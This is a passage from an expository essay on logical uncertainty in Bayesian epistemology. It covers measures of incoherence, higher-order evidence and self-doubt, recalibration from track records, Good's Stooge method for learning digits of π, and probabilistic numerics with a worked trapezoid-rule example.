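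The requirement can therefore apply only to agents that already violate the axioms, and the usual arguments for the axioms give such agents no reason to prefer one violation over another. If the digit is 7, credences of 0.1 and 0.3 in 7 are both irrational by the betting argument, and for the same reason. Smithies's ordinary standards are less strict, but they concern the quality of a person's reasoning. A student who checks a sum meets them better than one who guesses, but they do not imply that the checking student's remaining doubt must be a number or must change by Bayes' rule.

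### Measuring incoherence

An agent that cannot avoid violating the probability axioms could still benefit from distinguishing mild violations from serious ones. Rounding three credences of 1/3 to 0.33 makes them add up to 0.99, which is incoherent, but much less so than a credence of 0.9 in each of three incompatible outcomes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use Dutch books to measure how serious a violation is.

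In their set-up, a believer's credences fix the prices at which the believer will buy or sell tickets, and an opponent chooses the bets. Schervish and colleagues divide the guaranteed loss by the total size of the bets, because doubling every bet doubles the loss without changing the credences. They measure the size of each bet by the most the believer could lose on it, by the most the opponent could lose on it, or by the stake. The degree of incoherence is the highest ratio the opponent can achieve.

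Suppose a believer has credence 0.5 in each of three states, exactly one of which will occur. The opponent sells the believer a ticket on each state for 50 cents, and each ticket pays $1 if its state occurs. The believer pays $1.50, gets back $1 and loses 50 cents whichever state occurs.

| How to measure the size of a bet | Total for the three tickets | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Most the believer could lose | $1.50 | 1/3 |
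| Most the opponent could lose | $1.50 | 1/3 |
| Stake (the "neutral" index) | $3.00 | 1/6 |

The opponent sometimes leaves out a ticket to raise the ratio of guaranteed loss to total stakes. With credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, the three tickets together cost $1.60 and guarantee a loss of 60 cents on stakes of $3, a ratio of 0.2. Leaving out the first ticket reduces the guaranteed loss to 50 cents and the stakes to $2, so the ratio rises to 0.25.

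The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that an index of this kind measures only a believer's worst fault. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a neutral index of 0.05. If this person makes the same mistake about a hundred unrelated questions, the index is still 0.05, because the extra bets increase the loss and the total stake in the same proportion. Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing the loss by the largest single stake instead of the total, which gives 0.1 for one such mistake and 10 for a hundred.

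### Reasoning from incoherent credences

A measure of incoherence can guide a believer who has to form new credences. Suppose the believer with three credences of 0.5 must price a ticket that pays nothing in the first state, $1 in the second and $2 in the third. A coherent believer would multiply each payoff by the credence in its state and add the results. Seidenfeld and colleagues call this sum, here $1.50, a pseudo-expectation when the credences are incoherent.

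At that price, the new ticket leaves the believer no worse off. The opponent could sell it together with two $1 tickets on the first state and one on the second, at 50 cents each. The believer would pay $3 and get back $2 in every state, a sure loss of $1. The most the believer could lose on the tickets taken separately is $3, so the ratio is 1/3, the same as without the new ticket.

The rule needs a proviso, however. If the ticket pays $1 more in every state, the pseudo-expectation rises to $3, although the ticket never pays more than $3. With the same side bets, the believer now pays $4.50 and gets back $3. The most the believer could lose on the separate tickets is $3.50, and the ratio goes up to 3/7. Schervish and colleagues give the exact range of safe prices when size means the most the believer could lose. If the credences add up to q, which is more than 1, and μ is the pseudo-expectation,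 the range runs from

μ − (q − 1) × (highest payoff) to μ − (q − 1) × (lowest payoff),

except that the price must also lie between the lowest and highest payoffs. This allows 50 cents to $1.50 for the original ticket and $1.50 to $2.50 for the more generous one. When the lowest payoff is zero, the pseudo-expectation is safe as long as it does not exceed the highest payoff.

Seidenfeld and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend the formula for conditional credence. Suppose the believer must price a $1 ticket on the third state, and the seller will refund the price if the second state occurs. The formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 cents, and this price does not increase the believer's incoherence. They conclude that "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!" But they warn that setting a price in advance for a refundable bet differs from having a rule for changing one's credences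 after learning something, so the result provides only part of the support the requirement needs.

They have a further result about learning. It applies to a believer who uses Bayes' rule to estimate an unknown quantity from repeated observations, under these conditions:

- Finitely many numbers describe the quantity.
- The believer's starting density is above zero for every possible value, though it may be incoherent.
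- For each possible value, the believer has coherent probabilities for the observations, and these differ from one value to another.
- Given the true value, the observations are independent and have the same distribution.

With probability 1, the believer's credences then concentrate on the true value and the neutral index goes to zero.

Incoherent starting credences need not matter. For example, a believer might think that a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and have credence 0.5 in each hypothesis, so that the credences add up to 1.5. After one head, multiplying each credence by the probability of heads under that hypothesis gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. Dividing these by their total removes the excess and gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the same credences that a believer who started with 1/3 in each would have.

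The conditions suit a Monte Carlo estimate of 2/π, which uses many random points, but not the calculation of one remote digit, which gives a single answer. They also require the believer to know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, and so to have no logical uncertainty about that part of the problem.

### The index and the digit of π

Seidenfeld and colleagues concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and they recommend measuring this incoherence with the neutral index. For a single price on a mathematical constant, the index is the distance between the price and the constant. Suppose Savage's remote digit is 7, so that a $1 ticket on 7 is worth $1 and a $1 ticket on 3 is worth nothing. A credence of 0.1 in 7 then has an index of 0.9, and a credence of 0.1 in 3 has an index of 0.1.

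Measuring bets by the most the believer could lose would not distinguish small errors from large ones. Someone who pays 10 cents for the worthless ticket is certain to lose 10 cents, which is also the most they could lose, so the ratio of the two amounts is 1. The ratio is also 1 for someone who pays 90 cents.

The neutral index grades these errors, but it doesn't seem to measure irrationality. The gambler has the same grounds for a credence of 0.1 in 7 as in 3, yet one is nine times as incoherent as the other on this index, only because of what the digit is. Comparing whole sets of credences makes the problem clearer. The last column of the table gives the total penalty under de Finetti's rule, which squares each credence's distance from the truth.

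| Credences about the ten digits, if the digit is 7 | Neutral index | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 in each | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 1 in 7, as a blind guess | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 3, as a blind guess | 1 | 2 |

The gambler with a credence of 0.15 in each digit has credences that add up to 1.5, an error that anyone who can add could find, yet has a lower index than the gambler whose credences add up to 1. Someone who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it counts as perfectly coherent if the guess is right. That happens one time in ten, so the guesser's average index is 0.9, the same as that of the gambler who spreads credence evenly.

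Smithies gives a similar example against judging credences by their distance from the ideal ones. A person is given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The reasonable credence in each is 0.5. A person who was more confident of the theorems would be closer to the ideal credences, but only by luck.

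For a remote digit, the index measures ignorance. If all ten digits counted as possible, it would instead measure a fault in the gambler's reasoning. The evenly spread credences would then have an index of 0, and the credences of 0.15 would have an index of 0.05. But counting all ten as possible would give up the assumption that only the true digit is possible, which is what made the gambler incoherent.

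### Why approximate coherence at all

If an agent cannot be coherent, trying to be nearly coherent may not be the best alternative. Smithies borrows an example from Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just lost a humiliating match. Ideally the player would shake the opponent's hand, but the player is so angry that going near the opponent could lead to an attack with a racquet. Leaving the court immediately is better than coming closer to the ideal by walking up to the opponent.

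Staffel argues that credences are different because the benefits of coherence come in degrees. Take the three credences of 0.5 again. The nearest coherent credences are 1/3 in each state, and lowering all three credences towards 1/3 helps at every step:

| Credence in each state | Certain loss on three $1 tickets | Squared penalty in every state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 cents | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 20 cents | 0.68 |
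| 1/3 | none | 0.67 |

Moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences reduces the squared penalty whichever state occurs. Other ways of becoming less incoherent may not. Credences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a neutral index of only 0.03, but their penalty is 1.63 if the second state occurs.

Savage's gambler would also do better to move straight towards the coherent credences, but cannot tell which direction that is without computing the digit.

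The gambler can still get some usable guidance from the squared penalty. If the gambler has no reason to favour any digit and gives all ten the same credence x, the penalty is (1 − x)² + 9x², whichever digit is correct. It is lowest when x = 0.1, and the gambler can work this out without knowing anything about π, so there is a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.15 even if both are incoherent. This reasoning applies only to someone who already has numerical credences and treats the digits alike, and it does not show how those credences should change once the calculation begins.

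## Evidence that one's own reasoning has gone wrong

Smithies's ideal agent could never learn anything that gave it a reason to doubt a logical truth. This is plausible for an agent that knows it never makes mistakes, but much less plausible for one that has just heard its reasoning may be faulty.

Philosophers who write about disagreement often discuss a restaurant bill. Suppose five friends add a 20 per cent tip to a bill of $180 and split the total equally. One diner works out in her head that each owes $43.20. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. The first diner is right, and her answer follows from figures she has read on the bill. Yet it seems she should become less confident, at least until they have both checked.

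*Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) gives a more extreme example. A logician has coffee with his friend Jocko, proves a theorem T, and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to serious errors in reasoning, and the rest are immune. Those affected notice nothing except sweaty palms, and the logician's palms are sweaty. Christensen thinks it would be irrational for the logician to remain certain of T, even if he is immune and the proof is correct.

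The colleague's report is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's own reasoning is reliable rather than about the question itself. Unusually, it matters only to the person it concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* contrasts it with the discovery that a red light is shining on a cloth that looks red. Anyone who learns about the light loses their reason to think the cloth is red, but a logician who went through the same proof without drinking the coffee can ignore the news about Jocko.

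### Why a flawless reasoner can doubt itself

Christensen uses M for the claim that the logician's belief in T is false and results from a mistake in his thinking. M entails not-T, so he must be at least as confident of not-T as he is of M. If he gives M any credence above 0, his credence in T must be below 1, which violates the second axiom of probability because T is a logical truth.

The violation also affects his credences about ordinary facts. Suppose he has credence 0.02 in not-T and 0.5 in rain. Because T is a logical truth, "not-T or rain" is logically equivalent to "rain", so coherence requires credence 0.5 in both. But not-T is also incompatible with rain, so the third axiom requires credence 0.52 in "not-T or rain".

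The logician might reply that his proof of T also proves that M is false. Christensen answers that someone whose proof was full of drug-induced errors could dismiss the colleague's report in the same way. The immune logician has a better proof than the others, but this does not entitle him to ignore evidence that he has made a mistake.

An ideal agent is in the same position, since whether it always reasons perfectly is a contingent fact. A long record without errors does not rule out an error in the next step, and neither does feeling clear-headed, since some impairments go unnoticed.

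Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent that doubts its own coherence can be made to lose money. It will accept a bet that pays a large sum if it is incoherent and costs a small sum if it is coherent, so it loses money if it is coherent. Christensen replied that this is not a real Dutch book, because the agent loses the bet only if it happens to be coherent.

Christensen argues against letting the agent doubt its reliability in general while remaining certain of T and certain that M is false. If it did the same for 10,000 theorems, it would have to conclude that it had accepted all of them without a mistake, and so that it was either extremely reliable or extremely lucky. But it would have no independent evidence for this. Christensen compares the agent to a driver who reads the fuel gauge, concludes that the tank contains what the gauge shows, and takes the match as evidence that the gauge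 is accurate.

He concludes that three ideals of rationality conflict for any agent with limited information:

- Credences should respect logic by being coherent.
- Beliefs about contingent matters should fit the evidence, including evidence about oneself.
- Beliefs about any subject should reflect what one believes about the reliability of the reasoning behind them.

Christensen keeps all three and thinks an agent has to balance them, as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. In the drug case, he thinks coherence should give way. He offers no formula for this and suspects that a formal system would have trouble capturing it. His argument therefore supports requiring an agent to be uncertain about its computations, but not requiring it to revise that uncertainty by Bayes' rule.

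### Two arguments about higher-order certainty

An agent has higher-order certainty if it is certain which credence it ought to have. For example, it may be sure that its credence in rain should be exactly 0.6 while being unsure whether it will rain. Skipper's *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?* compares an argument that rational agents must have higher-order certainty with an argument that they need not.

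The anti-dogmatism argument concerns Miss Modest, who believes on good evidence that she is more intelligent than average. She then reads that most people overrate themselves.

1. Miss Modest should lose some confidence when she reads this.
2. If she was rationally certain beforehand that her credence was the right one, she can be certain that any evidence to the contrary is misleading.
3. Nobody should change a credence because of evidence that they are rationally certain is misleading.
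4. So if she was rationally certain beforehand, she should not lose confidence, which contradicts premise 1.
5. So higher-order certainty is not rational.

Premise 2 assumes that she remains certain after the news. Standard Bayesianism requires this, because conditionalising cannot change a credence of 1. She would be dogmatic because she would be treating herself as an exception to a general rule without any independent reason to think she is one.

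The anti-akrasia argument starts from cases of epistemic akrasia, in which people hold beliefs that conflict with their own assessment of the evidence. Someone who has credence 0.8 in a claim but is certain it ought to be 0.1 is plainly akratic. Someone who has credence 0.8 and thinks it ought to be either 0.8 or 0.6 is mildly akratic, since they may be overconfident but cannot be underconfident.

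1. Epistemic akrasia is irrational.
2. To avoid it, one's credence must equal the average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely one thinks each is to be the rational one. Someone who is torn equally between 0.6 and 0.8 should have 0.7.
3. A rational agent can satisfy this condition on every question only if it is certain which credences are rational.
4. So higher-order uncertainty is not rational.

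Premise 3 is surprising, but Adam Elga found a short proof. The condition in premise 2 implies that, conditional on P′ being the rational set of credences, one's credence in any claim should equal the credence P′ assigns it. This includes the claim that P′ is the rational set. Conditional on that claim, one's credence in it is 1, so P′ must also assign it 1. Any set of credences that might be rational therefore assigns credence 1 to the claim that it is the rational set.

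*Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) gives an example of what goes wrong without that certainty. You and Selena have the same evidence, and exactly one of you is rational. Selena has credence 0.9 that she is the rational one, and you have credence 0.5 that she is. If she is rational, the rational credence in this claim is 0.9, and if you are, it is 0.5. The average of these, weighted by your credences, is 0.7, which is higher than your own credence. If you raise your credence to 0.7, the average rises to 0.84. Your credence equals the average only if it is 0.9, in which case you and Selena no longer disagree, or 0, in which case you are certain that you are the rational one.

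Skipper accepts the anti-akrasia argument and tries to avoid the charge of dogmatism by distinguishing a person's total evidence from their evidence about the original question. Before reading about the bias, Miss Modest thinks her evidence about her intelligence is equally likely to support a credence of 0.8 or 0.9, so her credence is 0.85. Afterwards she thinks it is equally likely to support 0.2 or 0.3, and her credence drops to 0.25. At both times she can be certain which credence her total evidence supports, although she is unsure which one the original evidence supports. This relies on the conjecture, which Skipper cannot prove, that allowing for doubts about her judgement, then for doubts about those doubts, and so on, leads to a figure she can be certain of.

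Skipper applies the same idea to a drugged logician. The logician's original evidence supports T to degree 1, but he is not certain that it does, so his credence in T should be below 1. This violates the axioms of probability, as Skipper recognises, so it does not help a Bayesian who wants to keep them.

### Whether to lower one's confidence

On Elga's view of disagreement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the diner's credence that she is right about the restaurant bill should be what it would have been before she did the sum, on the supposition that the two diners would disagree in these circumstances. Suppose each diner gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The probability that only the first is right is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and it is the same for the second. The probability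 that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability that they disagree is therefore 0.0975, so the first diner's credence that she is right should be 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

To reach this figure, the diner has to set aside her own calculation, even though it is correct and she remembers it. Elga and Christensen both accept this. If she could rely on the calculation, she could use it to prove that her friend was wrong.

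Thomas Kelly objects that ignoring evidence is irrational and makes rationality too easy to achieve. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. If both adopt credence 0.6 in their own conclusions, Ana seems to end up as rational as Anton. Christensen replies that Anton is still more rational, because he made no mistake at any stage. Kelly at first leaned towards letting people who had reasoned correctly keep their confidence, but later held that the answer depends on the strength of both the original evidence and the evidence about reliability.

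Michael Titelbaum defends correct reasoning more firmly. He argues that a rational agent is never mistaken about what rationality requires in its situation, since "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". This position best suits a coherent Bayesian, whose credence in T stays at 1 whatever the colleague says. Its drawback is clearest when people act on their conclusions. Suppose a pilot, Aisha, has correctly calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs thinking and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. She would be reckless to head out over the Pacific with passengers on board.

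Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that Aisha should remain confident that she has enough fuel, while also thinking that her evidence may well not support this. Suppose her instrument readings entail that she has enough. They still entail it after she checks her altitude, so suspending judgement would break the rule that one should believe what one's evidence entails. One could add an exception to the rule for people with reason to doubt themselves, but Aisha could also get evidence that she had misapplied the exception. Either the exceptions never end, or some rule holds regardless of such doubts. If some rule does, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no reason why it should not be the original one.

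Sophie Horowitz points out that if Aisha keeps trusting her calculations, she can count each one as a success, build up an excellent record, and conclude that altitude never affects her. Lasonen-Aarnio has since argued that even though Aisha's belief fits her evidence, we can criticise her disposition to ignore such warnings because it usually leads to mistakes.

Dorst argues that higher-order uncertainty is often rational, and accepts that it always brings some akrasia with it. In one of his examples, you and another judge, Judy, have heard the same case and apply the same standards, and neither of you has any other information. If you were certain what the evidence supported, you would learn nothing from Judy being less confident than you. But you should take her opinion into account, so you cannot be certain of what it supports. His argument does not imply that it is ever rational to be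 confident of something while being confident that one should not be.

Miriam Schoenfield gives a reason to lower confidence that applies even to people who have reasoned correctly. She distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Similarly, being certain of a conclusion only if it is a theorem is an excellent plan for anyone who can follow it, but most people who drank Jocko's coffee cannot. Suppose the 99 per cent who are impaired reach a true conclusion only one time in ten, and the rest always do. About 11 per cent of all the coffee drinkers' conclusions are then true. Their average penalty under de Finetti's squared rule is 0.89 if they are all certain of their conclusions, but about 0.10 if they all have credence 0.11. Horowitz objects that judging plans by their results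 would also justify plans that have nothing to do with evidence, such as eating a sandwich before reasoning.

### Recalibrating from a track record

Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a rule for how much to change a credence in the light of one's past performance. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, starts from a calibration curve,

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y,

where P(q) is a person's credence in q and PR is an objective probability. The curve gives the objective probability of q when the person's credence in it is x. In a perfectly calibrated person, y always equals x. Psychologists find that people's high credences tend to be too high and their low ones too low. If a person knows the value of y for their present credence, the rule is

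new P(q) = P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

A forecaster's records might show that it rained on 140 of the 200 days when her credence in rain was 0.9. If she takes this 70 per cent as the objective probability, she should lower her credence to 0.7 the next time she arrives at 0.9. Similarly, if it rained on half the days when her credence was 0.3, she should raise 0.3 to 0.5. Her original assessment still matters because it determines which part of the record applies.

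Roush derives the rule from coherence, conditionalisation and the principle that one's credence should match what one takes to be the objective probability. She also gives a version for people who are unsure how reliable they are. Suppose a pilot has credence 0.9 that she has enough fuel and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that lack of oxygen has made this figure unreliable. If the figure is unreliable, she would put the chance at 0.5. Her new credence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

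These doubts are compatible with the axioms because they concern contingent facts, such as how often it rains when a forecaster expects rain. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that what credence a person has is also a contingent fact, and that people can be wrong about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a coherent forecaster who judges events one after another is not permitted to revise because of a finite record of poor calibration, however bad. Roush's method avoids this by representing the judgement about the record separately, as an explicit credence about reliability.

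The rule cannot do the same for arithmetic. If objective probabilities obey the axioms, "347 × 288 = 99,936" has an objective probability of 1 whatever anyone's credence in it is, so its calibration curve is flat. A student might instead keep a record of many sums and find that she is right 70 per cent of the time when she feels 90 per cent sure. The record is useful, but if she adopts a credence of 0.7 in this equation, she is incoherent. Roush's derivation assumes coherence, so it does not justify adopting that credence.

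### What conditionalising does with the doubt

By the calculation above, a sixth friend who hears the two diners' answers but has not seen the bill can have credence 0.49 that each share is $43.20. This violates no axiom, because the total on the bill is an ordinary unknown fact to the friend. The same credence would violate the axioms for the diner who has read the bill, because the figures she knows entail the answer. For the same reason, two coherent diners who had both read it would never have disagreed.

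In the drug case, too, whether Jocko drugged the coffee is a contingent question, and a coherent logician can treat the colleague's report like any other testimony and become 99 per cent confident that he is impaired. But his credence in T remains 1, and he will use that certainty as evidence about himself. Suppose again that impaired people reach a true conclusion only one time in ten, while immune people always do. Since he is certain that his conclusion about T is true, his credence that he is immune rises by Bayes' rule from 0.01 to 0.09. It rises to 0.50 after a second theorem and 0.91 after a third. He is reasoning as the driver did with the fuel gauge, and every step is correct conditionalisation.

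Similar trouble can arise over empirical conclusions. Skipper adapts an example of Christensen's in which a scientist, Dr. Scientia, plans an experiment for Monday. She knows on Sunday that outcome A would support her hypothesis, and that on Monday a drug will prevent her from recognising what the outcome shows. On Sunday, her credence in the hypothesis given outcome A and the drug should be high, since the drug has no effect on the experiment. On Monday, after she sees A, it seems that her credence should be low, although conditionalising would make it high. One proposed solution is that on Monday she also learns "I am drugged now", but Skipper notes that Schoenfield has cast doubt on it.

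Christensen considers letting the logician be uncertain whether the sentence "T" is true, given that he seems to have a proof and may be drugged. Daniel Garber had suggested something similar for a different problem. Garber's version still requires certainty about every truth of propositional logic, and Christensen sees no reason why proofs of those truths should be immune to the drug. He also worries that the confidence such a model allows would depend only on the logician's seeming to have a proof, so that a careful reasoner and a careless one with the same reasons for self-doubt would deserve the same confidence.

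## Treating a calculation or a search as an experiment

Although a coherent agent cannot doubt a theorem, it can be uncertain about any contingent claim. This suggests a way to learn from a calculation while keeping every axiom of probability. The agent finds a contingent question whose answer settles the result of the calculation, then investigates that question with ordinary statistics.

### Good's Stooge and the digits of π

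The statistician I. J. Good imagined a statistician's assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who sees all the data but reports only what the statistician has asked to hear. Researchers who run a blind trial do something similar when they arrange not to learn which patients received the drug. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to show how a coherent person might learn a digit of π.

Their Statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 and wants the next decimal. She also knows that a circle of radius r has area πr², and that a square with its corners on the circle has area 2r². A point chosen at random in the circle therefore lands in the square with probability 2/π. Oddly, she does not know her own credence in this event. By long division she can work out only that 2/π lies between 0.636618 and 0.636621, so she cannot say whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a ticket that pays $1 if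 the point lands in the square.

The Stooge helps her as follows:

1. The Stooge draws a circle of radius √2 around the origin, so that the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1).
2. The Stooge picks points in the circle at random. A point is in the square if both its coordinates lie between −1 and 1, which is easy to check.
3. For each point, the Stooge tells the Statistician only whether it fell in a region S. She knows that one can construct S with ruler and compasses, and nothing else about it.
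4. The Statistician writes θ for the unknown probability of landing in S. Her prior, meaning her credences before any data, is uniform between 0 and 1. She conditionalises on each report.

Seidenfeld and colleagues suppose that the Stooge picks 10¹⁶ points and that a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall in S. The Statistician then has credence above 0.999 that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that θ is 2/π, and dividing 2 by any number in that range gives a result that begins 3.141592. The Stooge can therefore report that her probability is at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal of π is 2.

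The Statistician has obeyed the axioms and conditionalised throughout. She never had a credence between 0 and 1 in a sentence of arithmetic, because she treated θ only as the relative size of an unspecified region.

The Statistician has, however, violated the principle of total evidence, which says that credences should rest on everything one knows. Good himself defended this principle with the well-known argument that a person who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. If the Stooge told the Statistician that S is the inscribed square, she would have to set θ equal to 2/π, and coherence would then require her to be certain of the digit before the Stooge had picked any points. She also has to disregard her long division. Her uniform prior gives a probability of only two in a million to the range in which she knows 2/π lies.

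Seidenfeld and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, the Stooge cannot ignore what S is, because scoring each point requires knowing where the square lies. Second, the Statistician has to give the Stooge instructions, so she needs a precise account of what she knows about π to find a suitable substitute for it. They see no general method for doing this. A person working alone would have to play both parts, using the fact that θ is 2/π to set up the experiment and ignoring it when interpreting the results.

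The method is also impractical for the remote digits that Savage had in mind. The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so each further decimal takes a hundred times as many points, and the thousandth would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. An ordinary algorithm produces a thousand decimals almost instantly, but its steps are not independent random observations, so the Statistician's model cannot use them.

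The dispatcher's search for a shortest route can also be an experiment. Suppose the dispatcher has a promising route, tries 3,000 of the 479,001,600 orders at random, and finds none shorter. Starting with equal credence in every possible number of shorter routes, the dispatcher should now have about 95 per cent credence that fewer than one order in a thousand is shorter. But one in a thousand is nearly half a million routes, and the credence that no shorter route exists is only about 3,001 divided by 479,001,600, or six in a million. The dispatcher has learned that shorter routes are probably rare but still knows almost nothing about the shortest one.

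### Probabilistic numerics

Researchers in probabilistic numerics use statistics in much the same way to describe the errors of deterministic numerical methods. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to Henri Poincaré. In 1896 he considered a function that is a sum of powers of x with unknown coefficients, gave the coefficients independent normal distributions, and asked for the function's probable value at a new point, given its values at some others.

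In 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine recommended treating rounding errors as random, although they knew that these errors are strictly "very complicated but uniquely defined number theoretical functions" of the inputs. Oates and Sullivan interpret the recommendation as a shortcut, since random variables are easier to work with than the exact errors.

In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to the solution of a system of linear equations even when one knows every number in it. Their reason is that probability can represent missing information as well as randomness, and an unfinished computation leaves information missing. One of their examples is the integral of exp(−sin²(3x) − x²) from −3 to 3, which has no simple formula even though a computer can evaluate the function at almost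 any x in nanoseconds. According to the *Rejoinder for "Probabilistic Integration"* (2018), work of this kind has prompted new thinking about what it means to "know a function", a question that the statistician Persi Diaconis discussed in 1988.

*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a numerical method as Bayesian if it solves a certain kind of inverse problem, in which one infers an unknown object from limited information about it. For an integral, the unknown object is the function being integrated, the information is its values at chosen points, and the output is the distribution for the integral obtained by conditionalising on those values. A method that meets this definition satisfies the part of the requirement that concerns revision by Bayes' rule.

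### An integral worked through

The integral of e^x − 1 from 0 to 1 is e − 2, or about 0.7183. Suppose an agent does not use this fact and evaluates the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Its prior treats the function as a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at 0. The path's change over any stretch of length h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, and changes over separate stretches are independent.

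The eleven values divide the interval into ten panels of width 0.1. With n panels of width h = 1/n, the agent's posterior, meaning its credences after the data, follows in three steps:

1. Given the values at the two ends of a panel, the average path between them is the straight line that joins them. The expected area under the path is therefore the area of a trapezium. Adding the panels gives the trapezoid rule, a standard way of approximating integrals.
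2. The path can still wander on either side of the line. At distances s and t from the left end, with s no greater than t, the covariance of its deviations from the line is s(h − t)/h. Integrating this over all pairs of distances gives the area a variance of h³/12.
3. Deviations in different panels are independent, so their variances add up. The total is n × h³/12 = 1/(12n²).

The agent's credences about the integral therefore form a normal distribution, with the trapezoid estimate as its mean and a standard deviation of 1/(n√12). For n = 10, the estimate is 0.7197 and the standard deviation is about 0.029. The true error is 0.0014, about a twentieth of the standard deviation.

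One can try to improve the match by multiplying the Brownian motion by a constant, which changes the standard deviation but not the estimate. One choice is the constant that makes the observed changes most probable.

| Panels | Trapezoid estimate | True error | Stated standard deviation | The same, with a fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7197 | 0.0014 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.718296 | 0.000014 | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |

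The fitted constant helps, but with 100 panels the stated standard deviation is still 36 times the true error. This is because a Brownian path is jagged everywhere, whereas e^x − 1 is smooth, and the trapezoid rule is much more accurate for smooth functions.

The prior also does not reflect the curve's upward bend. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, so the trapezoid estimate must be too high, yet the agent has credence 1/2 that the integral is higher than the estimate. A tangent to the curve lies below it, so five rectangles of width 0.2, with the heights of the curve at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, give a lower limit of 0.7154. Anyone who knows which way the curve bends can therefore prove from the same eleven values that the integral lies between 0.7154 and 0.7197.

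A smoother prior would suit this function better, but no prior suits every function. Hennig and colleagues tested two priors on exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), one with jagged paths much like Brownian motion and one with very smooth paths. The smooth prior's estimate converged faster to the true integral, and its stated error shrank about as fast as its actual error. They then repeated the test on a function drawn at random from the jagged prior. This time the trapezoid rule was the best possible estimator and its stated error was accurate, while the smooth prior's stated error was far too small.

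### Two ways to read the probabilities

Albert Sul'din showed in 1959 that the trapezoid rule has the smallest average squared error for functions that behave like Brownian motion. Mike Larkin treated the whole normal distribution over the integral's value as the result of the computation, and the trapezoid estimate as a convenient summary of it. Oates and Sullivan regard this as the fundamental step.

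Their formulas agree, but the probabilities can be about different things. Someone who writes an integration program does not know which functions its users will supply. This is ordinary uncertainty about the future. A coherent programmer could represent it with a Brownian prior and choose the trapezoid rule for that reason. Joseph Kadane and Grzegorz Wasilkowski proved in 1985 that the method with the lowest average error over a population of problems is the Bayes-optimal choice for someone whose prior matches that population.

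Once a user supplies e^x − 1, however, the programmer is no longer uncertain which function will arrive. The demand for Bayesian uncertainty about one's own computations depends on Larkin's reading, in which 0.029 describes uncertainty about this particular integral.

Hennig and colleagues justify such uncertainty on the grounds that an integration program has only finitely many values to work with, while an exact answer would in principle need infinitely many. This is a good justification for a program that can evaluate a function but cannot inspect its formula. For such a program, the remaining values are ordinary unknown facts, so its uncertainty is not logical uncertainty and does not conflict with the axioms. A person who has written down the formula, like the Statistician, has to treat a known function as though they knew only eleven of its values.

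Bayesian solvers for differential equations take this further. *Bayesian Inference of Discretization Error Means in ODEs via Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) explains that they start with a prior over possible solutions and treat the statement that the solution satisfies the equation as an observation. The user already knew the equation, since it defines the problem.

The agent in the integration example doesn't doubt every calculation either. It also calculates e^0.1 − 1, but treats the result as an exact observation and gives it credence 1.

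### When the program has all the data

In linear algebra, the program often holds the entire problem in memory, so any uncertainty about the answer does not come from missing inputs. Jonathan Wenger and colleagues introduced computation-aware Gaussian processes in 2022 for problems of this kind. A Gaussian process, such as Brownian motion, is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

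Predicting a function from N noisy observations with a Gaussian process requires solving Kv = y for the vector v, where y lists the observed values and K is the N × N matrix of their variances and covariances. The usual exact method takes a number of steps proportional to N³, so people with large datasets often use an iterative method and stop it early. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) divides the uncertainty in the resulting prediction into two parts. Mathematical uncertainty comes from having limited data and would remain even after an exact solution. Computational uncertainty comes from stopping early and falls to zero after N iterations.

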